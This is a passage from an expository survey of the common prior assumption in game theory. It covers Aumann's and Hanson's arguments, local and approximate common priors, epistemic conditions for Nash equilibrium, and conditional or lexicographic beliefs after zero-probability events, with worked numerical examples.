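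The reply does less to answer the other objections. Hédoin calls the reply tautological, since someone who doubts that equal information produces equal beliefs will reject the first assumption. Aumann wrote that there was no evidence that people could have common knowledge that their priors differed, and Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample. Dekel and Gul's difficulty also remains, because at the stage where nobody knows anything, player 1 would have to assign some probability to not knowing the statement, which she in fact knows.

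In the side-bet game, however, players 2 and 3 both have the cell {L, R} once player 1 has moved, so nobody has to imagine anything of this kind. Aumann's first assumption, about equal information, requires them to agree about L even if the common prior gives {L, R} probability zero. It is therefore stronger than the common prior he derived from it, which allows beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1.

### Tracing beliefs back to birth

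It is hard to identify a stage at which everyone had the same information, because people's experiences differ from birth and their genes differ before that. In a 1985 draft of his paper on correlated equilibrium, Aumann appealed to a stage before these genetic differences. Gilboa's *Why the Empty Shells Were Not Fired* (1992) explains the argument and why Aumann removed it before publication.

One argument for a common prior treats a person's genes as information. Before receiving this information, each player is an "empty shell", which can reason but does not know which person it will become. The shells are identical, so they have the same prior. At birth, each shell learns its genes and updates its prior.

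Gilboa notes that this argument for a common prior relies on a principle of insufficient reason. It assumes that differences between people need an explanation and similarities do not, but one could equally ask why different people should be alike.

Aumann himself found a more serious flaw. Suppose two shells, *a* and *b*, have word for word the same beliefs, including "I am more likely than the other shell to become player 1." Then *a* thinks *a* is more likely to become player 1, and *b* thinks *b* is. Their identically worded beliefs are therefore different probability distributions over the same facts.

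We could try to prevent this by having the shells use names instead of "I". But to know whose interests to pursue, *a* needs to know "I am *a*" and *b* needs to know "I am *b*", so their information is no longer the same. If they lack this knowledge, no message can supply it. For example, telling both shells that the one by the window is David doesn't help a shell that doesn't know whether it is by the window. Gilboa concludes that rational shells can never be in exactly the same position.

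The flaw concerns what the shells believe about themselves, so they could still agree about tomorrow's weather. In a game, though, players are often mainly uncertain about what they and the others will do.

### Explaining where different priors came from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors without assuming that people ever had the same information. His argument concerns what one person can consistently believe about how people got their priors.

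Suppose you learned that you are sure fleas sing only because an experimenter had altered your brain. It would seem irrational to keep the belief. Hanson extends this thought to ordinary priors. Each person has a "pre-prior", which describes what that person would think about the world, and about how people get their priors, before knowing which priors people in fact received. Different people may have different pre-priors. The main requirement, called pre-rationality, links each person's prior to that person's own pre-prior:

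*q*ᵢ(*E*, given that the priors are *p*₁, ..., *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(*E*)

Here *q*ᵢ is person *i*'s pre-prior, *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s prior and *E* is any event. In words, your prior should be what you get by conditioning your pre-prior on the fact that you and everyone else have these particular priors.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first gives an infinite universe probability 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. Suppose also that the first astronomer thinks a random draw of genes decided who got which prior, and that the draw had nothing to do with the size of the universe. Her pre-prior must then give an infinite universe the same probability whichever prior she received. She therefore can't satisfy pre-rationality, which requires this probability to be 0.8 if she received the higher prior and 0.2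 if she received the lower one.

The first astronomer can keep her prior only by believing that she would have been given a high probability for an infinite universe exactly when one was more likely. She must also believe that the second astronomer's prior is connected with the truth only through its connection with hers. The usual laws of inheritance do not support this, because they treat the two astronomers alike. Hanson makes the same point about beliefs that children pick up from the adults around them.

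Hanson concludes that people who update by Bayes' rule must have identical priors if they hold similar enough views on how they came by those priors. Someone who thinks her own upbringing was unusually good at producing true beliefs can still disagree with everyone else.

Hanson's argument avoids Gilboa's problem, because each pre-prior belongs to a particular person from the start. But it also relies on a hypothetical stage, as Hanson acknowledges, since nobody ever held a belief before having a prior. A critic who rejects Aumann's stage of ignorance could reject this one for the same reason. The argument also does not apply to beliefs conditional on events of probability zero. Hanson defines conditional probability as a ratio, so pre-rationality does not restrict what players 2 and 3 think about L and R if both priors give {L, R} probability zero.

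### Reasoning in the same way

Hédoin proposes dropping prior beliefs and asking instead whether people reason alike. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis's theory of conventions. Suppose you and I break off a conversation, and you say you'll come back to the same place tomorrow. I expect you to return, you expect me to expect it, and so on. According to Lewis, this happens because we both have reason to believe you said it, and your saying it indicates to both of us that you will return and that we both have reason to believe you said it.

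"Indicates" is weaker than "logically implies". A red light indicates that the cross traffic will keep moving, but does not logically imply it. Drivers infer it by an inductive standard, which is a habitual way of drawing conclusions from evidence. The inference is safe only if other drivers use the same standard.

Hédoin calls people symmetric reasoners if they reason by the same standards and believe this of one another. Hédoin shows that if such players can infer from the situation what everyone will do, and each player's predicted action is the best response to the others', then one can construct a model in which the players have a common prior. On this reading, the prior results from how the players reason, and none of them need ever have held it as a belief.

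This leaves open why people would reason alike. Hédoin suggests that members of a community may do so because they share a history, and quotes the economist Herbert Gintis's view that common priors come from a common culture. He acknowledges that symmetric reasoning is a strong assumption and that its practical importance remains to be shown. It is most plausible for situations that people meet often, such as traffic lights. There may be no shared standard for an unexpected move in a game.

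### Learning from shared data

Shared history could also produce agreement through evidence. On this view, if people with different priors watch the same events for long enough, the data will outweigh their original opinions, and they will bring nearly the same beliefs to the next game.

Take two people who want to know how often a bent coin lands heads. One starts out as if she had already seen 9 heads and 1 tail, and gives heads a probability of 0.9. The other starts as if he had seen 1 head and 9 tails, and gives it 0.1. They then watch the same tosses, half of which land heads:

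| Tosses seen | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.536 | 0.464 |
| 10,000 | 0.5004 | 0.4996 |

Gilboa mentions general results of this sort by Blackwell and Dubins and by Kalai and Lehrer. Roughly, two people's forecasts of future data converge if neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible. A person certain that the coin would always land heads could not apply Bayes' rule after the first tail. Hédoin adds that learning from repetition also requires believing that the causes at work are stable, and people may differ on this too.

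People can agree about future data and still disagree about what explains it. Suppose a sensor in a factory flags 20% of parts and never flags a good one. It could be that 20% of the parts are faulty and the sensor catches them all, or that 40% are faulty and it catches half. Statisticians call such a model unidentified, because different explanations would produce the same data. If one engineer gives the first explanation probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, each new part is equally likely to be flagged under both explanations, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. After a million parts, the engineers agree exactly about the flags but still hold 0.9 and 0.1 about the faults. To settle the question, they would need a different kind of data, for instance from opening some of the parts that the sensor did not flag.

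People can also read the same signal differently. Suppose Ann and Bob both give a new drug a 0.5 chance of working. Ann thinks a laboratory's reports are right 80% of the time, and Bob thinks they are right only 20% of the time. If the laboratory issues three favourable reports, each from an independent test of the drug, Ann's odds that the drug works rise from 1:1 to 64:1, or a probability of about 0.985. Bob's fall to 1:64, or about 0.015. Their beliefs diverge even though both applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same data, because they had the same prior for the drug but not for the drug and the reports together. More reports will not bring them into agreement unless they have some other way to find out whether the laboratory was right.

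Biased learners may fail to agree for a different reason. Zimper (2007), in *Half empty, half full and the possibility of agreeing to disagree*, models optimists and pessimists using Choquet expected utility, a theory in which the weights people put on events need not add up as probabilities do. In general, their beliefs do not converge to the true probabilities, and people who receive the same information can converge to different beliefs. This weakens the case for assuming that real people have come to agree, though not the claim that fully rational people would.

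Players who watch a game many times are like the two engineers when it comes to positions the game never reaches. Suppose player 1 in the side-bet game always chooses Out. Player 2 gives probability 0.9 to player 1 picking L if it ever did anything else, and player 3 gives this 0.1. Out is equally likely whether player 1 would otherwise have picked L or R, so neither probability changes, even after both players have watched a thousand rounds.

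## Common priors at one state, approximate common priors, and priors shared by some players

Several economists have responded to objections such as Dekel and Gul's by assuming less than a full common prior. Some assume one only at the actual state, others measure how far beliefs are from having one, and others assume only as much of it as a particular result requires.

### Agreement at the actual state

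Bonanno and Nehring begin with the actual state, which describes what people believe about the world, about each other's beliefs, and so on. A state is reachable from the actual state if somebody thinks it possible, or thinks that somebody else thinks it possible, and so on. An event is common belief if it holds in every reachable state. Unlike common knowledge, common belief can be false, because people may give probability zero to the actual state.

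A local common prior at a state is a single probability distribution that meets two conditions. First, it gives positive probability to the set of reachable states. Second, for each player and each reachable state, if it gives positive probability to the event that the player has the beliefs they hold in that state, then conditioning on that event must produce those beliefs.

In the side-bet game, this condition holds at Out and fails at L. At Out, players 2 and 3 both know that player 1 chose Out, so no other state is reachable, and the distribution that puts probability 1 on Out is a local common prior. At L, the reachable states are L and R. A local common prior at L would have to give {L, R} positive probability, and its conditional probability of L given {L, R} would have to be both 0.9, to match player 2's belief, and 0.1, to match player 3's, which is impossible.

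These beliefs satisfy the ordinary definition but violate the local one, though only at L and R. If everyone follows the equilibrium strategies, the actual state is Out, and the beliefs players 2 and 3 hold there do not include what they would think after L.

If players 2 and 3 instead both gave L probability 0.5, they would have a local common prior at L that puts 0.5 on each of L and R. This prior does not have to match player 1's strategy, which gives both states probability zero.

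### Comprehensive agreement

A local common prior is only a mathematical property, and Gul objected that we don't know what we accept when we accept one. Bonanno and Nehring answer him with an equivalent condition on two people's present beliefs. If all their beliefs are common belief, having a common prior means having the same beliefs. If some of their beliefs are private, the condition requires them to agree only on the aspects that are common belief.

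They use an example of Gul's to work out which aspects to include. Suppose Ann knows whether it is raining and Bob does not. Bob gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5, and Ann thinks these two values are equally likely whatever the weather. All of this is common belief. The model has four states, and the table gives the value of an asset in each.

| Weather | Bob's probability of rain | Value of the asset |
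|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Dry | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Ann and Bob have no common prior, because the ratios around the loop of four states multiply to 1.5. Aumann's theorem does not show this, because the only event for which both people's probabilities are common belief is the one that contains all four states. But it is common belief that Ann values the asset at 0.11 and Bob at 0.12, because each person's expected value is the same in every state. Ann's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 when it is raining and 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11 when it is dry. Bob's is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 if he gives rain probability 0.4, and 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.12 if he gives it 0.5.

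Two people are in comprehensive agreement if, for every aspect of their beliefs, it is never common belief that the aspect has one value for the first person and a different value for the second. An aspect is anything we can work out from a person's probabilities, provided that whenever two distributions give the same value, every mixture of them gives that value too. Probabilities of events, expected values and best choices in a given decision all qualify.

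The rule about mixtures excludes degrees of certainty. Suppose Carol has seen how a coin landed and Dan has not. It is common belief that Carol is certain and Dan is undecided, but this is only a difference in information. Carol would be equally certain after heads and after tails, whereas an even mixture of those two beliefs is as undecided as Dan's belief.

Bonanno and Nehring prove that two people have a local common prior at a state exactly when they are in comprehensive agreement there, meaning that there is nothing on which they commonly believe they differ. This answers the complaint that a common prior refers to an imaginary earlier stage, because assuming a local common prior means assuming only this agreement. Common belief involves every level of beliefs about beliefs, and by Lipman's theorem no condition on a fixed number of levels could have been enough.

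The result explains what the assumption means but gives no reason to believe it. A critic who thinks rational people with the same information may disagree can also accept that they may commonly believe they disagree. The result is also weaker for three or more people, where the equivalent condition is a local version of the no-betting condition in Samet's theorem. Each person in a bet assesses a different payment, so the condition no longer means that people agree about one thing. Bonanno and Nehring are unsure whether the condition makes sense without an earlier stage.

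### False beliefs

In another of Bonanno and Nehring's examples, one person knows how to spell Harsanyi's name. The other is sure that the spelling is "Harsaniy" and that this is common belief between them. The model has two states, the actual one and one in which "Harsaniy" is correct and both people know it.

A prior that puts probability 1 on the misspelling is a local common prior even at the actual state. It reproduces the mistaken person's beliefs, and it doesn't have to reproduce the other person's actual beliefs because it gives them probability zero. The mistaken person thinks the two of them agree, which means their disagreement can't be common belief, so they are also in comprehensive agreement.

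Bonanno and Nehring therefore define a strong version, in which the local common prior must also give the actual state positive probability. In the example, the strong version holds at the state where the misspelling is correct but fails at the actual state. The mistaken person has the same beliefs in both states, so a prior that gave the actual state positive probability would, after conditioning on those beliefs, still give some probability to the correct spelling, which that person thinks impossible.

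The strong version holds exactly when a local common prior exists, nobody has false beliefs, and it is common belief that nobody does. Rationality doesn't guarantee the second condition. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, treat correct beliefs as a local property, which can hold in one state and fail in another. In their framework, a rational person always believes that her own beliefs are correct, even when they are not.

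The weak version is purely a consistency condition and is too weak for some results, such as Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium. Under the strong version, common belief in rationality implies that the players' actual actions have positive probability in some correlated equilibrium.

*Fundamental Agreement* gives two conditions for a common prior without assuming outright that people's beliefs are true. There must be no commonly believed disagreement, and people must have the same beliefs about what is commonly believed, a condition called "Shared Worlds". The two people in the spelling example violate Shared Worlds, since only one of them thinks that the misspelling is common belief. If it is common belief that both conditions hold, the people's beliefs fit a common prior that gives positive probability to the beliefs they actually hold.

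Bonanno and Nehring also reinterpret the spelling example as one person at two dates. At the first date she is certain that the misspelling is correct and expects to remain certain. By the second date she has learned the correct spelling, which she had thought impossible. Players in sequential games must revise their beliefs in the same way when they see a move they had given probability zero. Bonanno and Nehring conclude that a general theory of beliefs should not assume that beliefs are always true.

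### Measuring the distance from a common prior

Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, keeps the ordinary model with all its states and asks how much changes if its beliefs narrowly fail to have a common prior. Since a player usually has many priors, Hellman chooses one for each player, together with a single distribution that serves as a compromise, so as to bring the priors as close as possible to the compromise. With *n* players, the prior distance is

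the smallest possible value of (1/*n*) × Σᵢ Σ_ω |*x*ᵢ(ω) − *p*(ω)|

where *x*ᵢ is one of player *i*'s priors and *p* is the compromise. The prior distance is zero exactly when there is a common prior. With two players, it is half the sum of the differences between their two closest priors.

We can work it out for Ann and Bob. In the order of the table, their closest priors are:

| | Rain, 0.4 | Rain, 0.5 | Dry, 0.4 | Dry, 0.5 |
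|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5/22 | 5/22 | 6/22 | 6/22 |
| Bob | 4/22 | 6/22 | 6/22 | 6/22 |

The differences add up to 2/22, so the prior distance is 1/22, or about 0.045.

Hellman proves that this number limits how much players can expect to gain from bets in which the payments add up to zero and each player's best and worst outcomes are at most 2 apart. The prior distance is greater than *d* exactly when there is such a bet from which every player, in every state, expects to gain more than *d*. Suppose Ann sells Bob 200 units of the asset for $23. Bob expects them to be worth 200 × 0.12 = $24, and Ann expects to pay out 200 × 0.11 = $22, so each expects to gain $1. Bob could lose as much as $23 or gain as much as $21, a range of $44. If we shrink the bet so that this range is $2, each player expects to gain $1/22, the most possible under the theorem.

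The prior distance also limits disagreement about events, because if it is common knowledge between two people that they give an event probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, these can differ by at most that distance. In the side-bet game, players 2 and 3 each have only one prior on {L, R}, and the prior distance there is 0.8, which equals their disagreement about L. Including Out in the model reduces the distance to zero, so Hellman's measure, like the ordinary common prior, does not detect this disagreement.

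A small prior distance does not rule out betting, because larger stakes allow larger expected gains. But if the distance were one in a billion, two players could each expect to gain a dollar only with about a billion dollars at stake, and limited budgets and dislike of risk would usually prevent such a bet. Hellman presents this as a reply to the worry that a modeler who gives up the common prior can explain any behaviour.

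The measure does not depend on the priors with which people actually began. Hellman gives an example with eight states in which the players start from different priors:

| States | 1–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's prior for each state | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Player 2's prior for each state | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |

Player 1 then learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and player 2 learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. After conditioning, each player thinks all the states in his cell are equally likely. They would have the same beliefs if they had both started with probability 1/8 for every state, so the prior distance is zero.

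More information can reduce the prior distance but never increase it. If every player initially gives positive probability to each state in each of his cells, splitting cells brings the distance to zero by the time the total number of cells reaches the maximum in Hellman and Samet's formula. Ann and Bob have four cells and the maximum is five, so one split is enough. For example, if Bob learned the weather in the cell where he now gives rain probability 0.4, this would break the loop and give them a common prior.

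Recent work keeps the common prior and relaxes common knowledge instead. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (Pacuit and Yang, 2025) extends a theorem by Monderer and Samet, later improved by Neeman, to measures of belief more general than probability. The theorem replaces common knowledge with common *p*-belief. An event is common *p*-belief if the actual state belongs to some set of states in which everybody gives probability at least *p* both to the event and to the set itself. By the improved theorem, if people with a common prior have common *p*-belief of their posteriors, the posteriors differ by at most 1 − *p*.

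Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, use two numbers, δ and ε, to measure how far two people are from common knowledge of their posteriors *q*₁ and *q*₂. They consider an event *B* that differs, for each person, from some event the person can recognise by at most a fraction δ of *B*'s probability. At most a fraction ε of *B*'s probability may lie outside the event that the two people have these posteriors. If 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the posteriors differ by at most (2δ + ε) / (1 + δ), which is about 0.14 when δ and ε are both 0.05. The theorem also covers models with infinitely many states, but, like Aumann's, it does not apply when the prior gives *B* probability zero.

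### What Nash equilibrium needs from a common prior

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) asked what players must know or believe for Nash equilibrium to result. In their main results, each player chooses a definite action and has a conjecture, a probability distribution over the other players' actions. A player's mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. Knowing something here means assigning it probability 1.

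In a two-player game, the players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, even without a common prior, if each player knows both players' payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational. Suppose Colin thinks that Rowena might choose some action. He knows her payoffs, her conjecture about him, and that she is rational, so this action must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same holds for Rowena's conjecture about Colin. Read as mixed strategies, the conjectures therefore each give positive probability only to best replies to the other.

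With three or more players, two further problems can arise. Two players may have different conjectures about a third. Even if they agree, a player may think that the actions of two others are correlated, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently.

Aumann and Brandenburger's second theorem rules out both problems by assuming a common prior. Suppose this prior gives positive probability to a situation in which all players know the payoffs and that everyone is rational, and their conjectures are common knowledge. Then all the other players have the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The common prior matters because a player whose conjecture is common knowledge has the same conjecture whichever action he takes, so under the prior his action is independent of everyone else's.

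One of their examples has no common prior. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena gets 1 if their choices match, Colin gets 1 if they differ, and the other player gets 0. Matt chooses West or East without seeing their choices. West gives him 3 if their choices match and 0 if they differ, while East always gives him 2.

Rowena and Colin each think that the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and both expect Matt to choose West. Matt also thinks that each of them is equally likely to choose either side, but he thinks they will match with probability 3/4, so West is worth 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 to him and he chooses it. Everyone is rational, all the conjectures are common knowledge, and any two players agree about the third. But if Rowena and Colin chose independently with equal probabilities, West would be worth only 1.5 and Matt should choose East, so the conjectures are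 not a Nash equilibrium.

Rowena assigns probability 1/2 to a match whichever side she chooses, so all her priors do too. All of Matt's priors assign it probability 3/4, so both players would be glad to bet on it.

Aumann and Brandenburger mention that one could drop the common prior by assuming directly that the players agree about each other and treat the others' actions as independent. Everyone would then need to know the conjectures, but the conjectures would not need to be common knowledge. They find independence doubtful as an assumption, though, and prefer to derive it.

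### Using less of the common prior

Barelli (2009), in *Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria*, replaces the common prior with a weaker condition called action-consistency. Some of the bets that a common prior rules out depend on what someone privately thinks, so nobody could settle them if that person lied. Action-consistency rules out only bets on events that people can verify, such as the players' actions.

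Ann and Bob's bet on the asset depends on whether Bob gives rain probability 0.4 or 0.5. If people could verify only the weather, no bet would attract both of them in every state. Ann knows the weather, so she would accept only a bet that she wins in both rain and dry weather, and Bob would then lose in both. Matt and Rowena's bet depends only on actions, so action-consistency still rules out their beliefs.

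Barelli uses action-consistency to weaken the common knowledge requirements in Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem and in Aumann's result on correlated equilibrium. Action-consistency retains the part of the common prior assumption that concerns players' actions, without requiring agreement about much of what they believe.

Bach and Tsakas (2014), in *Pairwise Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, impose conditions only on certain pairs of players. We can picture the players as points and draw a line between each pair that has to meet the conditions. The lines must connect all the players, and must still connect the rest if we remove any one of them. With four players, a ring is enough:

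1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 1

If we remove player 1, the lines still link players 2, 3 and 4, and agreement about player 1 can pass along them from pair to pair. Players 1 and 3 have no line between them, so player 1 does not have to believe that player 3 is rational. With three players, every pair needs a line, because removing one player leaves only two, who must be linked directly. But consistency within each pair does not imply a common prior for all three, as the three-state cycle showed.

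"Out, sign, sign" in the side-bet game is consistent even with Aumann and Brandenburger's original theorem, which assumes a full common prior. If it is common knowledge that player 1 will choose Out and that players 2 and 3 plan to sign, the players share a prior that assigns probability 1 to this combination. All three are also rational in the theorem's sense, because these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The theorem places no condition on what players 2 and 3 would believe after L or R, so their beliefs there can differ by any amount.

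## Beliefs after events of probability zero

An ordinary common prior does not restrict what players 2 and 3 believe about L and R. Their shared prior puts probability 1 on Out, so it is compatible with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 after L or R. Aumann's agreement theorem does not apply to them for the same reason. *The Quantum Agreement Theorem* (2025) lists positive prior probability as a condition in its version of the theorem.

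Giving L and R a tiny positive probability would not produce agreement either, unless the players' priors matched exactly. Suppose player 2 starts with 0.999 on Out, 0.0009 on L and 0.0001 on R, and player 3 has the same numbers with L and R swapped. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.0008. Bayes' rule now applies, but once Out is ruled out, player 2 still gives L probability 0.9 and player 3 gives it 0.1. Bach and Perea (2013), in *Agreeing to disagree with lexicographic prior beliefs*, use an extreme case in which one person ends up certain of an event and the other certain that it is false, however close their priors were. They warn against dismissing unlikely events as unimportant. In sequential games, moves that players expect not to see can strongly affect how they play.

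To apply the Harsanyi doctrine to L and R, we therefore need to describe what people would believe even after events they had given probability zero.

### Conditional probability systems

The mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced a suitable description in 1955, for a different purpose. He wanted to handle natural "distributions" whose total is infinite. For example, no probability distribution makes all whole numbers equally likely, but if we know that a number is between 1 and 10, we can still give each possibility a probability of 1/10. Rényi therefore started from conditional probabilities instead of deriving them from unconditional ones.

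A conditional probability system consists of a family of conditioning events, none of them empty, and a probability distribution *p*_G for each conditioning event *G*. The distributions must satisfy two rules:

- *p*_G(*G*) = 1, so a person who learns *G* is certain of *G*.
- *p*_G(*E*) = *p*_G(*F*) × *p*_F(*E*) whenever *E* is part of *F*, *F* is part of *G*, and both *F* and *G* are conditioning events. This is the chain rule.

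For players 2 and 3 in the side-bet game, the systems are:

| Conditioning event | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| {Out, L, R} | Out 1 | Out 1 |
| {Out} | Out 1 | Out 1 |
| {L, R} | L 0.9, R 0.1 | L 0.1, R 0.9 |

Both columns satisfy the chain rule. For player 2 and L, it requires 0 = 0 × 0.9, and for player 3 it requires 0 = 0 × 0.1. The rule places no limit on beliefs immediately after a surprise, but it requires ordinary conditioning afterwards. Suppose player 1 had a third unexpected move, M, and player 2, on learning that player 1 had not chosen Out, gave L, M and R probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If player 2 then learned that the move was not R, the chain rule would require a probability of 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3 for L.

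Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) brought conditional probability systems into game theory. The players communicate through a mediator, and a communication equilibrium requires that no player expect at the start to gain by misreporting or disobeying. The sequential version uses a conditional probability system to extend this requirement to every later point in the game, including points that follow events of probability zero.

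If players 2 and 3 instead share one system, they have the same distribution for {L, R} and so assign the same probability to L. At least one of them then refuses to sign, so "Out, sign, sign" is no longer an equilibrium.

A common system is a stronger assumption than a common prior. Players 2 and 3 share the first two rows of the table, but their common prior is the first row alone. The definition of a system does not require different people to share the third row. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, use a separate system for each type of each player and point out that the types' initial beliefs come from a common prior only in special cases.

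### Lexicographic beliefs

Another way to describe such beliefs, developed by Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel in 1991, is to give each person an ordered list of distributions. The first distribution is what the person expects. The second describes a possibility that the person considers infinitely less likely but has not dismissed, and so on down the list. These beliefs are called lexicographic because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties.

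Player 2's list in the side-bet game has two levels:

- Level 1: Out 1
- Level 2: L 0.9, R 0.1

To find a belief after a surprise, the player takes the first level that gives the observed event positive probability and applies Bayes' rule there. Level 1 gives {L, R} probability zero, so player 2 uses level 2 and gives L probability 0.9.

The list also affects choices made before the surprise. Suppose player 2 expects player 3 to sign and has to choose a plan at the start. At level 1, signing and refusing both give player 2 a payoff of 0, because player 1 chooses Out. Player 2 breaks the tie at level 2, where the expected payoff is 0.7 from signing and 0 from refusing. With an ordinary prior that puts probability 1 on Out, player 2 would be indifferent between the plans.

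The two descriptions are closely related. Rényi showed in 1956 that an ordered family of measures generates any conditional probability system in which the union of any two conditioning events is also a conditioning event. For example, a line drawn on a square has zero area, but we can use length to find the probability that a point on the line is in its left half. Similarly, in the side-bet game, the first measure gives Out positive probability and gives L and R zero, so we use the next measure to compare L and R.

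Bach and Perea replace the common prior in Aumann's theorem with a common ordered list of priors. Every state has positive probability under exactly one prior in the list, and each person forms a single posterior from the first prior that gives their information positive probability. Bach and Perea prove that if people share the whole list and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal.

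The proof repairs the step in Aumann's argument that fails for the side-bet game. Let *M* again be the smallest event that is common knowledge, and let *k* be the first level that gives *M* positive probability. If a person gives event *E* probability *q* in every cell inside *M*, then for each such cell π,

*p*ᵏ(*E* and π) = *q* × *p*ᵏ(π)

where *p*ᵏ is the distribution at level *k*. If level *k* gives the cell positive probability, this is Bayes' rule, because all higher levels give the cell probability zero. If level *k* gives the cell probability zero, both sides are zero. Adding up the cells gives *q* = *p*ᵏ(*E* and *M*) / *p*ᵏ(*M*), and the denominator is positive. Everyone uses the same *M* and the same *p*ᵏ, so everyone has the same *q*. In the side-bet game, *M* is {L, R} and *k* is 2.

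Bach and Perea also prove that if two people's lists differ at any level, they could receive information that would make it common knowledge that they disagree. It is enough for both to learn that nothing on the levels above the difference has happened. For players 2 and 3, this is the news that player 1 did not choose Out. However small the difference is, and however far down the list, the posteriors can still be 1 and 0. Bach and Perea regard this as a reason to doubt that people must agree. They find it "highly demanding and somewhat implausible" that people should share both their main view of the world and every view they would adopt if that one turned out to be wrong.

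Even a fully shared list does not guarantee agreement if people keep using the lower levels after they receive information. Bach and Cabessa (2023), in *Lexicographic agreeing to disagree and perfect equilibrium*, allow this by making each posterior a list as well. To form it, a person removes every level that gives the information probability zero and conditions the others on the information. Their counterexample has four states and two people with a common list:

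| Level | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Alice learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns nothing. If Alice learns {1, 2}, her first-level posterior puts probability 1 on state 1 and her second-level posterior puts probability 1 on state 2. If she learns {3, 4}, they put probability 1 on states 3 and 4 respectively. In both cases, she gives the event that the state is odd probability 1 at the first level and 0 at the second. Bob gives it probability 1 at the first level and 2/3 at the second. These probabilities are common knowledge.

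Bach and Cabessa prove that the first-level posteriors must be equal if the whole lists of posteriors are common knowledge. The second posteriors can differ because Alice and Bob don't always draw them from the same level of the prior. When Alice learns {3, 4}, her second posterior comes from level 3 and Bob's comes from level 2. To rule this out, Bach and Cabessa assume that, in every state, each level of the prior gives positive probability either to everyone's information or to nobody's. Agreement then holds at every level. Players 2 and 3 always have the same information as each other, so they satisfy this condition automatically. If their lists were common knowledge, they would have to agree completely about L and R.

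### Agreement without a common prior

Tsakas (2018), in *Agreeing to Disagree with Conditional Probability Systems*, proved two agreement theorems for people whose beliefs form conditional probability systems. The first applies to people who share some conditioning event, and the second removes that restriction. Both theorems require the systems to come from a common prior wherever the conditioning event has positive probability. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, drop this requirement and ask what else could produce agreement.

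The model has a finite set of states and two people, Alice and Bob. Each person has a family of conditioning events and a system of conditional probabilities. Each family must cover all the states and contain the union of any two of its events, as well as their intersection if it is nonempty. In any state, a person's information is the smallest of their conditioning events that contains that state. A person is certain of an event if their system gives it probability 1 conditional on this information, and knows an event if it contains every state in this information.

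The smallest conditioning events can overlap, so they need not form a partition. Suppose a phone rings in one state and is silent in the other. A person who hears the phone learns that it is ringing, but a person who hears nothing draws no conclusion from the silence. The conditioning events are {ring} and {ring, silence}. If the person gives {ring} probability 1 when they have learned nothing, in the silent state they are certain that the phone is ringing but do not know it.

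Yang and Brandenburger's theorem uses three conditions:

- **Certainty reflection.** If a person gives an event probability *q*, the person is certain of giving it *q*. In the phone example, this would fail if the person gave {ring} probability 1/2 after hearing nothing. They would then think it possible that they were in the ringing state, where they would give {ring} probability 1.
- **1-closedness.** If a person who learned *G* would be certain of some smaller event inside *G*, that smaller event is also one of the person's conditioning events.
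- **Local consistency.** In the actual state, Alice and Bob have the same distribution for the smallest event that contains this state and belongs to both of their families. They may have different distributions for other events, including the set of all states.

The theorem covers two people, Alice and Bob, who both satisfy certainty reflection and 1-closedness. Suppose that in some state they have common certainty that Alice gives an event probability *q*_A and Bob gives it *q*_B, meaning that both are certain of these probabilities, both are certain that both are certain, and so on. If local consistency holds in that state, then *q*_A = *q*_B.

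Their first example shows why a shared prior is not enough. There are four states, and Alice and Bob have these systems:

| Person | Learns | Is then certain of |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} | *d* |
| Alice | {*a*, *d*} | *d* |
| Alice | {*b*, *c*} | *b* |
| Bob | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} | *d* |
| Bob | {*d*} | *d* |
| Bob | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | *c* |

Both expect *d* at the start, as the players in the side-bet game expect Out. The only event in both families is the set of all four states, so local consistency holds everywhere. Suppose the state is *b*. Alice learns {*b*, *c*} and gives *b* probability 1. Bob learns {*a*, *b*, *c*} and is certain that the state is *c*, so he gives *b* probability 0. Alice would also learn {*b*, *c*} at *c*, so Bob is certain that she gives *b* probability 1. Alice is certain that the state is *b*, so she is certain that Bob learned {*a*, *b*,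 *c*} and gives *b* probability 0. The same reasoning applies at every further level, so the disagreement is common certainty.

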